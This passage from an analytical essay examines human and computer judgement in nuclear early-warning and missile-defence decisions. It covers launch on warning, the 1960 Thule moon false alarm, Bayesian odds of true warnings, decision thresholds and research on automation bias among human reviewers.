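Other defenders thought Parnas was asking too much. *Computing for SDI* (1985), a draft filed under the initials of the computer scientist John McCarthy, argues that no law of computer science rules out reliable software that has never been used in war, and that a defence need not be perfect to deter an attack. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found a significant probability that software problems would make the defence fail catastrophically. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* disputed that finding. The United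 States never built the system, so neither view was tested in practice.

Parnas was arguing against building the defence, and he did not suggest that people would do the work better. He asked whether any human being could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight. People are also untested against a real attack. Borning noted that the missile attack conference, which would include the president, had never taken place. He also retold a story from a book by Daniel Ford, who asked the general in charge of NORAD's combat operations to demonstrate the telephone for such a conference. The general picked it up and nothing happened. He later explained that he hadn't known he had to dial 0 for the operator.

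### Launching before the warheads land

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an attack, before any enemy warhead has exploded. The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate once there is proof of it. Planners in both superpowers considered launch on warning because missiles were becoming accurate enough to destroy other missiles in their silos.

Borning thought it irresponsible to adopt a policy that assumed warning computers would never fail. In 1979 and 1980 the officers had enough time to notice that a computer was wrong, and launch on warning would take most of that time away. Such a policy need not be automatic, but the less time there is, the more of the decision planners have to make in advance. Marsh's model of the American warning system supported his concern. She concluded that accidental nuclear war was not very probable under "launch under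 attack", a term some writers reserve for a launch on firmer evidence, but significantly more likely under launch on warning.

Borning objected to a proposal by Richard Garwin, a physicist and defence consultant. If American submarines became vulnerable, Garwin wanted the country to be ready to launch about 50 land-based missiles as soon as it detected a massive attack. Planners would decide the response beforehand, and national leaders would only judge whether such an attack was under way. The missiles could fly unarmed until they received a coded command. Garwin calculated that even if stray signals reached the missiles 1,000 times a minute, the risk that one would match the launch code by chance would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second.

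Borning accepted the calculation but thought it left out the more likely failures. Garwin's plan relied on infrared satellites alone, without waiting for radar. Satellites of the same kind could all misread the same event, in which case extra satellites would add little confidence. The Soviet Union might also retaliate if it saw 50 missiles coming, whether or not the missiles were armed.

The case for launch on warning rests on deterrence. An enemy that expects to destroy a country's missiles and command posts before anyone responds may be more tempted to attack. General Ellis of the Strategic Air Command testified that the option was useful because an enemy could not rule out its use. Bruce Blair, a former launch control officer, testified that American forces already relied on launch on warning in practice, because they had little confidence that they could absorb a first strike. He thought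 the warning system was not reliable enough to justify that reliance.

Blair proposed withholding any nuclear response for 24 hours after an attack. Submarines could survive that long, but the communications needed to send them orders might not. A country that wants people to assess a warning carefully therefore needs weapons and communications that can survive until they finish, and better warning software cannot provide these.

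### The moon over Thule

On 5 October 1960 NORAD's warning system reported a massive Soviet missile attack with a certainty of 99.9 per cent. A radar at Thule in Greenland had detected the rising moon. Nobody had thought of the moon when specifying the system, so, as Borning pointed out, proving that the software met its specification would not have helped. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was in New York for a United Nations meeting at the time, which made an attack on the United States less likely, but a radar could not measure that.

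Bayes' rule shows how much such knowledge should count:

odds after a warning = odds before it × (share of attacks detected / share of harmless events misread).

For the classifier in the first example, the term in brackets is 0.99 / 0.001, or 990. With the same sensor data, the chance that a warning is true depends on the odds beforehand. If those odds are one in 100,000, the chance is 1 per cent. If an officer has good reason to put the odds at one in 10 million, it falls to 0.01 per cent. In a grave crisis, with odds of one in 1,000, it rises to 50 per cent.

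Borning argued in 1987 that computers, including those using artificial intelligence, lacked common sense and usually gave no sign that they had reached the limits of their abilities. He credited human judgement with an essential part in containing the American false warnings. But context can also make a false report more convincing. On the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American commanders in Europe received four reports:

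| Report | Actual cause |
|---|---|
| Unidentified jets over Turkey | A flock of swans |
| 100 Soviet fighters over Syria | An escort for the Syrian president |
| A British bomber shot down over Syria | Mechanical trouble |
| A Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles | A scheduled exercise |

General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that the reports might set off NATO's war plan, which then consisted of one all-out nuclear strike against the Soviet Union. The reports were more alarming together because each made the others more believable.

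Human judgement may also get too much credit for the absence of a nuclear accident. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, attributes that absence to engineers who used conservative methods and kept unnecessarily complex software out of critical functions. A program can also use some context, such as the level of international tension or where foreign leaders are, but only the kinds of facts that its designers or its training data included. A person may recognise that an unlisted fact matters. The moon example shows why this is useful, but not how often people manage it.

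### Who answers for a mistake

Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, so the person or program deciding to fire has to be very sure. If acting wrongly costs W and failing to act costs F, acting is worthwhile only when the probability p of a real attack satisfies

p > W / (W + F).

If starting a nuclear war by mistake is 99 times as bad as retaliating late against a real attack, the threshold for retaliating is a 99 per cent chance that the attack is real, and the 91 per cent from two independent sensors isn't enough. The threshold for firing an interceptor is much lower. If wasting one is a thousandth as bad as letting a warhead through, the threshold is about 0.1 per cent, so even a warning with a 1 per cent chance of being true justifies a shot.

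The Eastport Study Group made a similar distinction in 1985, without the arithmetic. It wrote that human intervention was necessary to control strategic forces, but that a purely defensive force might not need the same degree of control. Its argument supports giving interceptors more autonomy than nuclear missiles. Borning agreed that activating a defence by mistake would be less serious in itself than launching a missile, but he feared that it could still start a chain of alerts on both sides.

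A computer could also apply a 99 per cent threshold, so irreversibility alone doesn't require a person. Another argument concerns responsibility. Marsh wrote that the president alone was responsible for using either launch policy. A lawsuit in San Francisco, still in progress when Borning described it, accused the defense secretary of already operating a launch-on-warning capability. The plaintiff argued that this usurped Congress's power to declare war. He also argued that it unlawfully passed the president's powers to subordinates, because the president would have no time to decide.

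Having someone to hold responsible does not make the decision better. It can also mean blaming a person who had little control, as Hawley thought the Army did after Patriot shot down the F/A-18. After a nuclear war, there might be no court or legislature left to demand an explanation.

Hill and Gerras, in a series for the US Army War College, ask whether an AI system programmed to minimise the risk to human beings might make more compassionate decisions than a leader whom AI only assists. It might, but people would first have to decide which risks the system should count and how to weigh them. They would then be responsible for its decisions, even though they had made their choices long before the crisis and knew less about it than the leader they replaced.

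### Minutes and numbers

Even a well-informed person may not have time to decide. According to Borning, radar would detect a Soviet ICBM roughly halfway through its 30-minute flight. Waiting for both kinds of sensor to confirm a warning would therefore leave about 15 minutes to assess it, reach the president, decide and send orders. Soviet leaders had even less time, because an American Pershing II missile launched from Europe would hit its target in 12 minutes or less.

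SDI would have allowed even less time. Borning expected its boost-phase weapons to act within about 90 seconds of detecting a launch, leaving national leaders virtually no chance to decide anything. Latham, a defence official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fast Track For C3I*, said that such a defence had to be activated within two to three minutes, and that in that time the defenders had "better make sure it isn't a friendly launch". He also called testing the system "an enormous challenge".

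The other difficulty is the number of objects. According to Adams, SDI's command system would have had to deal with tens of thousands of warheads and hundreds of thousands of decoys in about 30 minutes. If 1,000 people shared 100,000 objects equally, each would have 18 seconds per object. They would also have to use sensor data that Parnas suspected no human could interpret reliably.

A large attack mainly overwhelms people who have to choose targets. Deciding whether an attack is under way is a single judgement, and a large attack should make it easier, since hundreds of real missiles would show up on many sensors. The main problem in making that judgement is lack of time, so the size of an attack gives little reason to automate it.

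### Accepting the machine's answer

Even people who have enough time may do what the computer suggests. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. They warn that it can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control the system. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main dangers of military AI come from how people use it rather than from the technology itself.

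Automation bias can take two forms. Someone may accept the computer's answer without looking at other readily available evidence, or look at that evidence and still follow the computer. More time helps with the first problem but may do little for the second.

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges during a simulated flight. Some had help from a computer that was usually right. When the computer failed to point out an event, these students missed it 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students without the computer. When the computer recommended a wrong action, they followed its advice 65 per cent of the time, although accurate gauges in front of them contradicted it.

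An officer reviewing warnings acts rather like a second sensor. If the officer accepted all the true warnings in the first example and 65 per cent of the false ones, the share of true warnings would rise only from 1 to 1.5 per cent. If the officer still accepted all the true warnings but rejected 99 per cent of the false ones, the share would rise to 50 per cent. The 65 per cent figure is only an illustration, because it comes from students watching gauges rather than warning officers.

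Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied a setting closer to military work. They gave about 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. They varied the difficulty of the task and whether the adviser was described as highly competent. Earlier research on automation bias suggested that people trust machines too much, while research on "algorithm aversion" suggested that they become more cautious as the stakes rise.

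Horowitz and Kahn found that people's reliance on the algorithm depended on how much they knew about AI. Those with the least experience were slightly more likely to distrust it. Over-reliance appeared among people who knew a little, then levelled off among those who knew the most. A short course might therefore make operators trust the algorithm more without making them better at spotting its errors. However, the study compared different people and did not follow anyone through training. It was also a survey, which could not reproduce the pressure of a real warning.

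Researchers have done very little behavioural research on automation bias among soldiers. In a May 2025 survey experiment, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, considered a hypothetical military decision with advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst. Cadets are closer to the people who would use such systems, but they are still in training.

Experience on the job may matter as much as training. An officer who receives 100 false warnings for every true one will be right 99 per cent of the time by dismissing them all, and an operator whose computer is right 99 per cent of the time will do equally well by accepting everything it reports. Routine work reinforces both habits, even though they fail when it matters most.

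### What a reviewer needs

An advisory system formally leaves the decision to a person, but that person's real ability to decide depends on the conditions in which they receive the advice. Kahn and colleagues recommend reducing automation bias through training, design and procedures.

The person needs enough time to check what the software reported. If a reviewer has two minutes but needs three to reach another sensor's operator, they can only repeat the software's report. Planners can calculate the time available for review in advance by subtracting the time needed to detect the attack, contact the decision-maker and send orders from the missile's flight time. If too little remains for a separate check, adding a person will not improve the decision much.

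The check also has to use separate evidence. In 1979 the officers had satellite and radar data that did not pass through NORAD's faulty display. An AI system's explanation of its own warning is not separate evidence, because it comes from the same model and data. It may help a reviewer find a mistake in the reasoning, but a clear explanation could also make a false warning more persuasive.

Reviewers must be free to refuse, or to say that they don't know, and their refusal must stop the action. If a weapon fires unless someone objects, silence, confusion or a broken telephone line counts as consent. If it needs approval, the same failures prevent it from firing, which is safer for retaliation but can be fatal for a defence against an incoming missile. Horowitz (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the risks raised by recent studies include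 the possibility that AI could bypass human "firebreaks", the points at which people can stop a conflict from escalating. That could happen even with a reviewer in place, if other systems acted on a warning before the reviewer answered.

Finally, reviewers need practice at rejecting false warnings. If half the warnings in an exercise are true, officers get used to a share of true warnings about 50 times as high as the 1 per cent in the first example. Commanders could instead insert false warnings into exercises and count how many the officers reject, to measure the officers' error rate. They would have to keep the false data well away from the live displays, since a simulated attack reached NORAD's screens in November 1979.
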